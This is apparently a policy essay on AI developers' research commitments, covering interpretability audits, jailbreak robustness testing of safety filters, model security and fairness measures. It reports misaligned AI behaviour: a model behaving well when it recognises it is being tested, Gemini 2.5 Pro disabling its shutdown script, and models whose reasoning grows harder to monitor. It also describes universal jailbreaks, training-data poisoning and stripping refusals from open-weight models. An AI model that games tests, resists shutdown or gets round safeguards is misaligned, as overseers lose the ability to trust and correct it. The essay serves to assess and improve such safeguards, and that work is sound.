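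None of the three tools improved on the transcript alone. This held for both target models in the main test and for predictors from three different companies. The tools usually picked up both the relevant concept and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The researchers checked one tool's outputs for explicit statements that one caused the other, and found them with only 0.6% of the true claims. If a tool's output lists "parameter names" and "wrong range", the reader still has to guess whether the first led to the second.

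The experiment excluded methods that change activations, since a predictor that could change them might run the experiment instead of predicting its result. It therefore tests the first step described above but not the last, which establishes causes.

The same study had better results from training models on these experiments to predict their own behaviour. The models became substantially better at judging whether an edit would change their answers, including on prompts from a source absent from their training. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave weaker and mixed results. This is disappointing for explainability, because people mostly want an explanation in words, and a yes-or-no prediction is a poor substitute. A full investigation cost only about $1 to $2 in AI model fees, and cheaper models could do it for less than a tenth of that.

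### An audit before release

Interpretability has affected a safety assessment most clearly in Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. In Anthropic's usual tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour (harmful conduct that the developer did not intend) had dropped to 0%. However, the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one, so the result was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

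Nanda describes a simple remedy in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" with its activations on prompts about talking to a real user. The difference gave them a direction associated with recognising a test. They reran the tests while subtracting that direction, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

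This was useful because the original tests had stopped working and researchers could not fix them by reading the model's answers. The 8% rate comes from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, so it does not estimate how often the model misbehaves for ordinary users. The subtraction only partly removed the problem, and the true rate on the tests could have been higher. Sparse autoencoders, which had taken the field far more effort, did no better than this simple subtraction.

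### Whether the field deserves its own place

Amodei's 2025 essay makes the best-known case for spending more on interpretability. Amodei thought that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive by 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable for people not to understand how such systems work. He estimated that interpretability might take five to ten years to become a reliable way of diagnosing models, like an MRI scan, so AI this capable could arrive first. Anthropic set a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into the field.

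Amodei states openly in the essay that Anthropic had a commercial interest in interpretability, which it hoped to sell to industries that need explanations. He opposed a legal duty to carry out such scans because it was not yet clear what a law should require, and preferred that companies disclose how they use interpretability in testing. That position is reasonable given the science of 2025, but it leaves each company to decide how much research is enough.

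Hendrycks and Hiscott replied a month later that the field deserved fewer resources. Their main argument is that a leading model is too large for a short explanation to capture. Its weights take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph of explanation, less than a kilobyte. If anyone could compress the model that far, they argue, it would not have needed to be so large. A shorter explanation has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also list methods from the previous decade, including saliency maps and sparse autoencoders, that caused excitement and then disappointed.

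The size argument works well against a short explanation of everything a model does, but it is weaker against a short explanation of one decision, such as the Dallas circuit, or a very long explanation that software could search. Hendrycks and Hiscott still want developers to look inside models, and they recommend representation engineering, which studies and alters patterns of activity across many units at once. This counts as interpretability under the definition used here, and the subtraction in the Sonnet 4.5 audit is a similar technique. Much of their criticism is therefore about which interpretability research to fund.

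Google DeepMind's team reached a similar view from its own experience. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mostly trying to make them rebuild activations more accurately, and later thought it had learned little from that. It learned more by testing them on practical tasks. Autoencoders were good at finding things researchers hadn't thought to look for, such as a hidden goal, but simpler methods usually worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect. The team made autoencoders a lower priority and stopped making complete reverse engineering its main aim, though *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doesn't rule out that others could succeed at it.

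The team now sometimes studies a model's behavior without looking inside it. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the researchers read the model's written reasoning and found it was confused by conflicting instructions. They rewrote the prompt to give shutdown clear priority, and the model always complied. The team accepts that its new approach is broader than mechanistic interpretability. A government counting "interpretability teams" could therefore be counting teams that do quite different kinds of work.

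One objection in the comments on the team's statement is that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that nobody could have planned Newton's or Darwin's work around its uses. The team partly agrees. Its members differ on how much basic science to do and think part of the field should keep doing it, but they expect researchers to drift towards it anyway because they enjoy it. Cammarata's results partly support the objection, since they came from months of studying individual units, work that the practical approach tends to discourage.

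Anthropic's team has since moved in the same direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that over the past year the team has shifted from its earlier primary focus, fully understanding a model's mechanisms, towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team wants to catch misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and to trace the causes of real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets. It also continues some basic science.

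For the reasons Lindsey gives, this work is more urgent than it looked in 2025. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this trend continues, the methods that did best in *AuditBench* and the Gemini investigation will have less information to use, because they study a model only from the outside. Both laboratories have moved partway towards the critics' view of complete reverse engineering, but Anthropic now has a stronger reason to keep funding research on model internals.

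A survey of experts gives modest support for funding the field. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research and received assessments from 53. Respondents rated areas from 1 to 5 on importance, meaning whether solving an area's problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and on tractability, meaning whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. The number of raters is in brackets.

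| Research area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic understanding and limits of language models' reasoning | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (what a model represents internally but does not report) | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) |

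Agent monitoring, included for comparison, ranked fourth overall by the product of the two scores, while the first two interpretability areas tied for twelfth. Each area had three to eight raters, so one different answer could move a score noticeably. Experts also chose which areas to rate, so enthusiasts may have rated their own subjects. The gap between importance and tractability is still plausible because the work is slow. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that understanding models deeply probably requires larger programmes lasting several years.

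Funders can support interpretability without giving it a separate heading. *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), the research agenda of the philanthropic foundation Schmidt Sciences, groups its priorities by problem, such as forecasting misaligned behaviour. The foundation treats looking inside models as one possible method, and asks applicants when changing a model's internals has advantages over training that works on behaviour alone.

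It would probably be better for developers to promise to investigate why models behave as they do, from the inside where necessary, and to publish comparisons with simpler methods. A commitment that names interpretability does protect work that outsiders cannot do on closed models, and this work may become more necessary as models' written reasoning gets less informative. But a developer could meet a commitment to interpretability with years of small improvements to autoencoders, which is roughly what Google DeepMind's team regrets. Such improvements would be less likely to satisfy a promise to explain models' behavior and compare methods.

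Explainability for the people affected by these systems has received much less attention in this dispute. The expert survey defined severe harm as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic impact, so research that helps a rejected loan applicant correct a mistake was unlikely to score well. The two laboratories' statements mainly concern understanding and catching dangerous behaviour, so a developer could follow either closely without being able to give that applicant a better explanation.

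## Research on security and on robustness against misuse

The White House sentence on research lists robustness against misuse alongside interpretability. The term refers to how well a system's safeguards hold when someone deliberately tries to get harmful help, such as advice on making a chemical weapon. Most product testing doesn't involve an opponent like this, who can reword a failed request, keep trying for days and tell other people what worked.

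### Misuse, malfunction and theft

An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) treats preventing misuse and preventing malfunctions as separate goals. A chatbot that gives a nurse the wrong dose of a medicine has malfunctioned, even though nobody attacked it. A developer can estimate how often a model malfunctions by testing it on a large sample of ordinary questions, but this doesn't reliably measure the risk of misuse, because attackers look for the inputs most likely to make the model fail.

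Security research deals with theft, tampering and attack rather than with harmful requests. Theft includes copying a model's weights, and tampering includes planting material in its training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data made a model misbehave on particular prompts. Robustness against misuse depends on security, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters.

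Developers also act against customers who misuse their models after release. Closing the account of someone who asked for malware may prevent harm, but it is enforcement rather than research, and it doesn't make the safeguard any harder for the next person to defeat. A study of how to recognise such customers could count as research on robustness.

### Refusals, filters and monitoring

The first defence is to train the model to refuse harmful requests. People or other models rate its answers, and training rewards it for refusing. Developers also write attacks and train the model to resist them. This training works only partly, because nobody can specify the right behaviour for every situation and attackers keep inventing new methods.

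The second defence is a filter, a separate program that reads requests, answers or both and blocks the harmful ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds its filters. Staff list permitted topics, such as school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A model then writes many example requests and answers of both kinds, and Anthropic trains the filter on them. If a new danger appears, staff can edit the list and retrain the filter. The filter scores an answer while the protected model is still writing it and can cut it off.

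Monitoring comes after release. Automated systems and human reviewers look for patterns across many conversations that a filter judging one exchange would miss.

A developer can also restrict who gets a capability. OpenAI planned to limit the most powerful cyber capabilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). With this approach, the developer mostly has to decide which customers to trust, which is a more familiar problem than recognising harmful requests.

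Developers usually combine several of these defences. If three layers each missed 10% of attacks and failed independently, only 0.1% of attacks would get through. In practice, an attack that gets past one layer often gets past another, so part of the research is finding layers that fail in different ways.

### Measuring a safeguard

The most obvious measure is the share of attacks that succeed, but this depends heavily on who is attacking and how many tries they get. Bengio and colleagues cite developers' own figures, in which attackers with ten tries succeeded about half the time.

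A safeguard that refused every request would block every harmful one, so researchers also measure the share of harmless requests that a safeguard refuses. They also record how much extra computing power it needs, usually as a percentage of what the model already uses, and how many hours an expert needs to defeat it.

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 0.4% of the harmless ones. It therefore stops 95 harmful requests and lets 5 through, but it also blocks about 4,000 harmless ones, so nearly 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

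Cutting the rate of wrongful blocks to 0.05% would reduce their number from 4,000 to about 500. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% would stop only four more harmful requests, though one of those four could do more harm than all the wrongful blocks combined. The right balance depends on the subject. A developer can accept many wrongful blocks on questions about nerve agents, which few people need answered, but not on questions about computer code.

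The 95% figure also doesn't account for repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, since a filter may recognise the topic every time, or the attacker may learn from each refusal.

Researchers worry most about universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and Sharma and colleagues call it universal if it works reliably on the vast majority of requests in a subject. Building a weapon takes many correct steps, and an untrained person cannot tell which answers are wrong, so one correct answer is of limited use. The number of hours experts need to find a universal jailbreak is therefore a better measure of this danger than the share of single attacks that succeed.

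### Anthropic's studies of its filters

For their 2025 study, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a model protected by prototype filters. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. None got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, though some extracted part of the harmful information.

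The prototype refused far more requests than later versions did. The researchers then built a more practical filter for chemical weapons and ran automated tests using attacks it had not seen in training. The model with the filter refused more than 95% of these attacks, compared with 14% for the model without filters. The filter increased the share of real requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and the running cost by 23.7%. A developer that quoted these acceptable increases together with the 3,000 hours of human effort would be overstating its results, because those hours were spent on the prototype.

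Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, compared four designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They counted a serious weakness whenever a single attack method drew answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

| Design | Serious weaknesses found | Test requests | Running cost (first design = 100) | Real requests refused |
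|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter reading both together | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one for suspicious exchanges | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then a larger filter for suspicious exchanges | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last design uses a linear probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activations and is also used in interpretability research. The model has already computed these activations, so reading them takes almost no extra computation. The researchers estimate that, for one open model, a probe needs about a twenty-thousandth of the computation of even a small separate filter. In a month of trials on real traffic, the probe passed only about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger filter. Its mistakes also resembled the larger filter's less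 than a second ordinary filter's mistakes did, which made it a useful extra layer.

The clearest result is the fall in compute. If the first design needed about as much compute as the filter in the 2025 study, the last would add less than 1% to the compute used to run the model. The improvement in refusals is smaller than it seems. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier study's 0.38%, but their own version of the older design already had a rate of only 0.073%.

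The evidence that the last design is harder to defeat is encouraging but limited. In 198,000 requests and an estimated 1,736 hours, testers found one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to find. Nobody found a method that got the model to answer all eight questions at half the detail. At the first design's rate, testers would have expected to find three or four serious weaknesses, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The researchers also changed the protected model, the questions and the payments between some rounds.

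Test results can depend heavily on who does the testing. Testers in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak for the third design, but experts outside the programme found one after substantial effort with automated tools.

Attacks can also make a model's answers worse. In one of the team's tests, a model's accuracy on hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. Counting every answer as a success for the attacker therefore overstates some dangers.

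### Tests by a government institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests the safeguards of many companies' AI systems by attacking them. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute's experts found weaknesses in every system they tested. They also found progress when they compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. The earlier system's safeguards took 10 minutes to defeat, and the later system's took more than 7 hours.

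That comparison covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, gave figures of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A developer that published only its biological results would make its safeguards look stronger overall than they are. The institute's times also measure how long it took to get a model to comply, not whether its answers were correct or a novice could have used them.

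More capable models did not reliably have better safeguards. Using data from a public attack competition, the institute found that a model's score on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097). It concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources companies put into developing, testing and deploying them. This is good evidence for including robustness in the research commitment, because developers cannot expect the problem to disappear as their models improve.

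In 2026 the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on cyberattacks. Its experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how effective the final safeguards were. The six hours cannot be compared directly with the seven hours for biology, because the subjects and systems differ.

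Expert hours also become a less stable measure as attackers automate their work. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The same safeguard that took an expert 30 hours to defeat in January might take a machine much less time by December. Developers should therefore report when each test was done and what tools the testers had.

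### Models that anyone can download

Nearly all of these defences depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Some developers, including DeepSeek, publish their models' weights instead. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch off its filters and cheaply undo its training to refuse harmful requests. The developer cannot monitor how people use their copies or fix weaknesses in copies they already have. Davies estimated that open-weight systems are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

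Better filters on an open-weight model help the customers who choose to keep them, but they do little against a determined attacker. The developer therefore needs research on protections that are in the weights and survive further training by someone who wants to remove them.

One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that this works better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Training datasets are also so large that developers struggle to find every dangerous passage. On some subjects, they would want to keep the material, because the knowledge that helps someone attack software also helps a programmer repair it.

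The UK AI Security Institute published a test of this approach on open-weight protein models in October 2026. Filtering the training data removed the dangerous ability without doing much damage to the useful ones, but the effect did not necessarily last when someone trained the model further. This is probably the most important problem for developers of open-weight models to fund research on, and none of the research on closed models' filters solves it.

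Open-weight models also limit what safeguards on closed models can achieve. In another 2026 study, the institute found that two open models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. A closed model's safeguards can delay wide access to a dangerous ability by roughly the length of this gap, which gives defenders time to prepare. Because the delay is short, developers of closed models also have reason to support research on open ones. Such research is unusually easy to share because any university can download the models and test them.

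### Upkeep of a filter

A developer could collect new attacks every week, add them to its training data and retrain the same filter, and nothing in the White House or G7 texts would stop it from reporting all of this as research.

A developer has to maintain its safeguards anyway to keep its product usable and its customers safe. If this maintenance counted as research, the commitment would require almost nothing beyond running the business. There is still a reasonable argument for counting it, because even a very original filter will fail if nobody maintains it. Bengio and colleagues write that shifting threats require continual development, testing and refinement of safeguards, and the British tests suggest that sustained effort matters a great deal.

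A better test is whether the work produced a finding or method that would still be useful after the developer replaced the filter. Weekly retraining usually doesn't produce one, but Cunningham and colleagues' probe qualifies because another developer could build one for a different model.

Some projects begin as maintenance and turn into research. Cunningham and colleagues started by testing Anthropic's existing filters further, found two general classes of weakness and redesigned the system in response. Their first few weeks of work may have looked like maintenance. A developer can't always tell at the start whether a project is maintenance or research, but it usually can at the end of the year.

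Google's *Progress Report* (2026) already lists research, testing, mitigation, and monitoring and enforcement as separate parts of the company's work. In 2025, one Google team completed more than 350 exercises in which staff tried to provoke harmful content. This is substantial testing, but the number doesn't show how many exercises led to a new method. Google could add that information without reorganising its work.

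### Security research and small budgets

Experts surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues rated several areas of research on protecting AI models from theft as highly important, but did not expect $10 million over two years to achieve much in them. These areas of security engineering included access control, management of the keys that protect weights, the integrity of suppliers' hardware and software, and confidential computing, which shields data while a computer is processing it. The survey treated the cybersecurity of AI models and robustness as separate categories.

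O'Brien and colleagues recommend coordinated security programmes costing more than $10 million and running for two to five years. A developer could satisfy the wording of the G7 code with a few small university grants, but these would probably achieve little on these subjects. Much of the work also needs access to real data centres, which few universities have. Developers would use the money better by funding one programme together, especially as they depend on many of the same suppliers.

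### Findings too dangerous to publish

In July 2026, Anthropic published two advances in breaking cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos Preview model found better attacks on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither finding threatened systems in use. Anthropic shared the HAWK attack with the scheme's designers in June and gave the US government and industry advance copies of its results.

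Publication let outsiders check the work, but the HAWK attack was easier to check than the AES attack. Anyone could run the HAWK attack and see whether it succeeded. The model found the AES attack in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that even a computer-checked proof of such a result may need experts to confirm that it proves the right statement.

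Anthropic's July post left open what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with immediate effects in the real world. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers testing unreleased models at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but the National Security Agency had called the discoveries a "significant threat" earlier that week, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. Both descriptions can be right if attackers would need time to find or use the weaknesses.

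Only part of this work fits the research commitment. Finding flaws in the internet's cryptography can count as research on evaluation, since the companies were testing what their models could do before releasing them. It is not security research in the sense used here, because the flaws are not in an AI system. Both companies are also moving their own systems to newer cryptographic standards, which is routine maintenance rather than research. They are also strengthening safeguards so that their models will not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This is work on robustness against misuse, and it would count as research where existing methods are not good enough.

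Secrecy alone should not disqualify the work. Neither the White House sentence nor the G7 paragraph requires companies to publish their research, and publishing these methods could have helped attackers before defenders were ready. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports caution about disclosure but not slowing the research itself. Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, also co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

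The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). Both companies appear to be continuing it. If the report is right, the US government asked two signatories of the voluntary commitments to stop some of the testing it had asked them to advance in 2023. The commitments contain no rule for resolving such a conflict.

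If secret work counts, a company could falsely claim that any unpublished project is too dangerous to show. Counts of published papers also become less informative. At a minimum, someone outside the company should confirm that the work exists and what it concerns. The December findings partly meet that standard, because US agencies referred to them publicly three days before the joint statement.

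No one outside the companies has confirmed how much they spent or how many people took part. Anthropic published the cost of its July findings, about $100,000 in model fees for each. Publishing the same figure for the December findings might show an attacker how easy the search was, which is a reason to withhold it. A yearly total for all of a company's unpublished security research would reveal much less.

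## Research on bias, fairness and disinformation

Fairness researchers can look at the same figures and still disagree about whether a system is fair, because "fair" has several reasonable meanings that conflict with each other. This is less of a problem in security research, where researchers can usually agree on whether an attack worked.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of AI by Stanford University's HAI institute, illustrates fairness work with a bank that audits its credit-scoring model before launch. The bank compares approval and error rates across groups and corrects the problems it finds. Disinformation research covers false content that people spread deliberately and how AI helps them make it. When a chatbot invents a fact by accident, researchers usually call it hallucination, which is a separate problem.

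### Three meanings of "fair"

Suppose an employer uses an AI system to screen two groups of 100 applicants. Group A has 50 qualified applicants and group B has 20. In each group, the system accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and accepted | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified and accepted | 5 | 8 |
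| Total accepted | 45 | 24 |
| Share of those accepted who are qualified | 89% | 67% |

The system is fair if fairness means equal error rates, because qualified applicants have the same chance of being accepted in both groups, and so do unqualified applicants. It is unfair if fairness means equal acceptance rates, because it accepts 45% of one group and 24% of the other. It is also unfair if fairness means that accepted applicants are equally likely to be qualified in both groups. A manager who saw the last row might start to distrust successful applicants from group B.

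Fixing one of these differences creates another. The system could raise the qualified share of the people it accepts from group B to 89% by accepting the same 16 qualified people and only 2 unqualified ones. An unqualified applicant would then have a 10% chance of being accepted in group A and a 2.5% chance in group B. To accept 45 people from group B, the system would have to take at least 25 unqualified applicants, because only 20 are qualified.

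A little algebra shows that the conflict doesn't depend on these numbers. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the chance that the system accepts a qualified person, and *f* the chance that it accepts an unqualified one. Then:

acceptance rate = *f* + *p*(*t* − *f*)

share of those accepted who are qualified = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose *t* and *f* are the same for both groups but *p* differs. The acceptance rates can then match only if *t* = *f*, which means the system cannot tell qualified people from unqualified ones. The shares in the second formula can match only if *f* = 0, which means the system never accepts an unqualified person. A system can meet both conditions only by accepting no one. In general, such measures cannot all be equal at once when the groups differ in the quality being predicted. Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg and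 colleagues, published results of this kind in 2016.

More research funding will not remove this conflict, although a more accurate system reduces part of it. Researchers can also question the figure of 20 qualified applicants. If the employer judged qualification from old performance reviews in which managers had underrated people from group B, every number in the table would be misleading. A better measure of qualification might then help more than any adjustment to the system.

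A developer that promises to "improve fairness" should say which measure it means before it starts. Otherwise it could calculate several measures and publish only the one that improved.

### What developers publish

Chatbots mostly answer questions rather than accept or reject people, so researchers test them differently. A widely used benchmark called BBQ gives a model a short story about two people from different groups and asks, for example, which of them is bad at maths. The model should say it cannot tell in versions of the story that leave out the answer, but refusing to answer is wrong in versions that include it. The test can therefore detect both stereotyping and overcautious refusals to answer.

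Developers rarely publish results on benchmarks for safety and responsible AI. Stanford HAI looked for published results on nine of these benchmarks for seven leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the 63 possible results were missing, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two benchmarks. By contrast, almost all leading developers published results on the standard capability tests. Stanford HAI describes only one of the nine benchmarks, BBQ, as a measure of fairness and bias.

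The missing results make it difficult to compare companies or see whether a model is fairer than the one before it. They don't show that developers did no fairness research, since companies also run internal tests. The results are missing partly because a measure that suits a hiring tool may be wrong for medical diagnosis, but that is a weak reason to leave out BBQ, which anyone can run on a general-purpose chatbot.

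Outside researchers fill some of the gap. HELM Safety, a public set of tests, combines the bias test BBQ with four others on subjects such as self-harm and harassment. Most models released in 2024 and 2025 had average scores between 0.90 and 0.98 across the five tests. But if the tests count equally, a drop in a model's BBQ score from 0.95 to 0.75 would lower its average by only 0.04, so a serious problem with bias could be hard to notice.

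Such tests also miss some kinds of unfairness. A developer could do well on BBQ and still sell a product that barely works for people who speak a regional dialect. On a reasoning test with two possible answers per question, Mistral Medium 3.1 answered 90.0% of questions correctly in standard Slovenian but only 53.2% in the Cerkno dialect, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5 fell much less, from 99.8% to 88.6%.

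### When one improvement costs another

Making a system fairer can make it worse in other ways, and improving something else can make it less fair. In a 2024 experiment described by Stanford HAI, Kemmerzell and Schreiner trained models on four datasets of face images. They tried to improve fairness, privacy, explainability and robustness one at a time, and measured the effect on the others.

The privacy method added random noise during training so that nobody could pick out one person's data. It improved privacy on all four collections but reduced fairness, explainability and accuracy. Accuracy fell by up to 33 percentage points. The fairness methods worked only on the collection with the greatest demographic imbalance, and they reduced explainability and robustness on all four. Training on more varied pictures had the mildest side effects, but no method improved all four qualities.

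Wasif and colleagues found in 2025 that when institutions train a shared model without exchanging their records, stronger privacy protection can harm some of them more than others. It reduced the accuracy of a model that looks for Alzheimer's disease in brain scans by 14.8 percentage points. Hospitals with less data fared worse, and their missed diagnoses rose by 21.4%. Two methods that protected privacy with encryption instead of added noise kept fairness steadier but needed two to three times as much computing power. In that case, a developer could avoid much of the conflict between privacy and fairness by paying for more computing.

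A comparison of 11 language models by Cecchini and colleagues is weaker evidence. Llama 2 7B scored 0.98 for avoiding toxic text, while Mistral 7B, which did well on robustness, scored only 0.39. Different companies built these models with different priorities, so the scores do not show that improving robustness made any model more toxic.

The two experiments are better evidence of cause, but they used small, specialised models, and their numbers probably don't apply to a modern chatbot. They still give developers good reason to measure several qualities whenever they try to improve one. If a company reported only the gain in privacy from the Alzheimer's experiment, readers wouldn't learn that the model missed the disease in some patients.

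### Whether fairness research is safety research

Wang and colleagues gave Adobe no credit for "advancing AI safety research" when they scored companies on the White House commitments. The work they considered was a survey of research on bias and fairness in language models, and they wrote that they did not count fairness research as AI safety research.

This is hard to reconcile with Commitment 7, the source of the phrase about safety research, because its title includes research on "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination". Wang and colleagues took their four indicators from the paragraph under that title, and none of the four covers research on bias. Adobe therefore could not earn a point for its work on the subject. One more point would have raised its score on that commitment from one out of four to two.

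Some of their other decisions show how hard it is to draw the line. They credited Apple with safety research for a paper on making language models produce less toxic text, which is close to fairness research because toxic text often attacks particular groups. They counted Cohere's tests for toxicity and bias as reporting on societal risks, but not as safety evaluations, because the tests did not target severe risks such as weapons or child safety. Meta failed the societal risks indicator because its tests left out fairness and bias, while OpenAI passed it with an assessment of weapons risks and effects on occupations.

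The wording of the commitments favours treating bias and safety research as one broad category. Companies promise to look for bias, among other dangers, in red-teaming, and their first promise of safety research is meant to support that red-teaming. The subjects also overlap in practice. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic text and praise for Hitler shortly after an update relaxed its filters. An investigation of the cause would involve studying both bias and the failure of a safeguard. Stanford HAI lists fairness and safety in different parts of its framework, but even its definition of safety includes risks to human rights.

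The main argument for separate categories is that a company could hide neglected areas in a broad one. A developer could spend its whole safety budget on studies of bias, never examine whether its model helps people make weapons, and report a large investment in safety. It could equally do the reverse and neglect discrimination. Separate figures also show differences in growth that a combined total would conceal. Stanford HAI counted 641 papers on security and safety at six leading AI conferences in 2025, up 23% in a year, and 462 on fairness and bias, up 13%.

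Both arguments are right, but about different uses of the label. Fairness research should count towards whether a company kept its White House promise, because the promise mentions bias. To show how much it did, the company should report fairness research separately from work on severe risks. Papers or projects that fit both headings can appear under both, as they do in Stanford's count, as long as nobody adds the two figures together. A separate indicator for research on bias would have settled the Adobe case without anyone having to decide what "safety" means.

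### Official lists since 2025

The US government asked companies for research on bias in 2023 but has since dropped the subject from some of its own documents. In early March 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, sent a new research agreement to members of its AI safety consortium, according to Biometric Update. The trade magazine B&T, citing Wired, reported that the agreement no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills expected of members. It instead asked members to reduce "ideological biases". Earlier versions had encouraged researchers to find and fix biases related to gender, race, age or wealth inequality. The new agreement also dropped a reference to tools for tracking misinformation.

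All sixteen signatories of the White House commitments belonged to that consortium when Wang and colleagues scored them, so the new agreement probably reached every company that had promised the previous administration it would do research on bias.

In July 2025, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. An executive order that month required federal agencies to buy only language models that follow principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025).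 In 2026, NIST's AI consortium removed "safety" from its name. NIST said the change reflected expanded goals, including AI innovation and adoption, The National (2026) reported.

Britain made a similar change in February 2025, when its government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer focus on bias or disinformation, according to Fortune (2025). Both countries belong to the G7, whose code still includes a request that developers research both subjects.

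The American administration gives accuracy as its main reason. Its 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, argues that ideological biases built into models can distort their output, and it names DEI as one of the most destructive. One of its examples is a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied for people of other races. The concern has some basis. In February 2024 Google paused Gemini's images of people after the model drew historical figures with implausible ethnicities. Google explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for cases where this was plainly wrong.

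The G7 code groups bias and disinformation with human rights and democratic values. A practical reason to keep bias on the list is that a rejected applicant, who sees only one decision, cannot tell whether the system treats a whole group differently, so someone with access to many decisions has to check.

The two positions conflict less than their wording suggests. The complaint about images is an ordinary fairness complaint, since the same request got a different answer when the race changed. A developer could send a model thousands of paired requests that differ only in the group they mention, and use the results to meet both the order and Commitment 7. The two sides disagree mainly about unequal outcomes. In the hiring example, some advocates of DEI would want the system to bring the acceptance rates of 45% and 24% closer together. The administration would probably object that this sacrifices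 accuracy. The algebra shows what would be lost with each choice, but it cannot settle that dispute.

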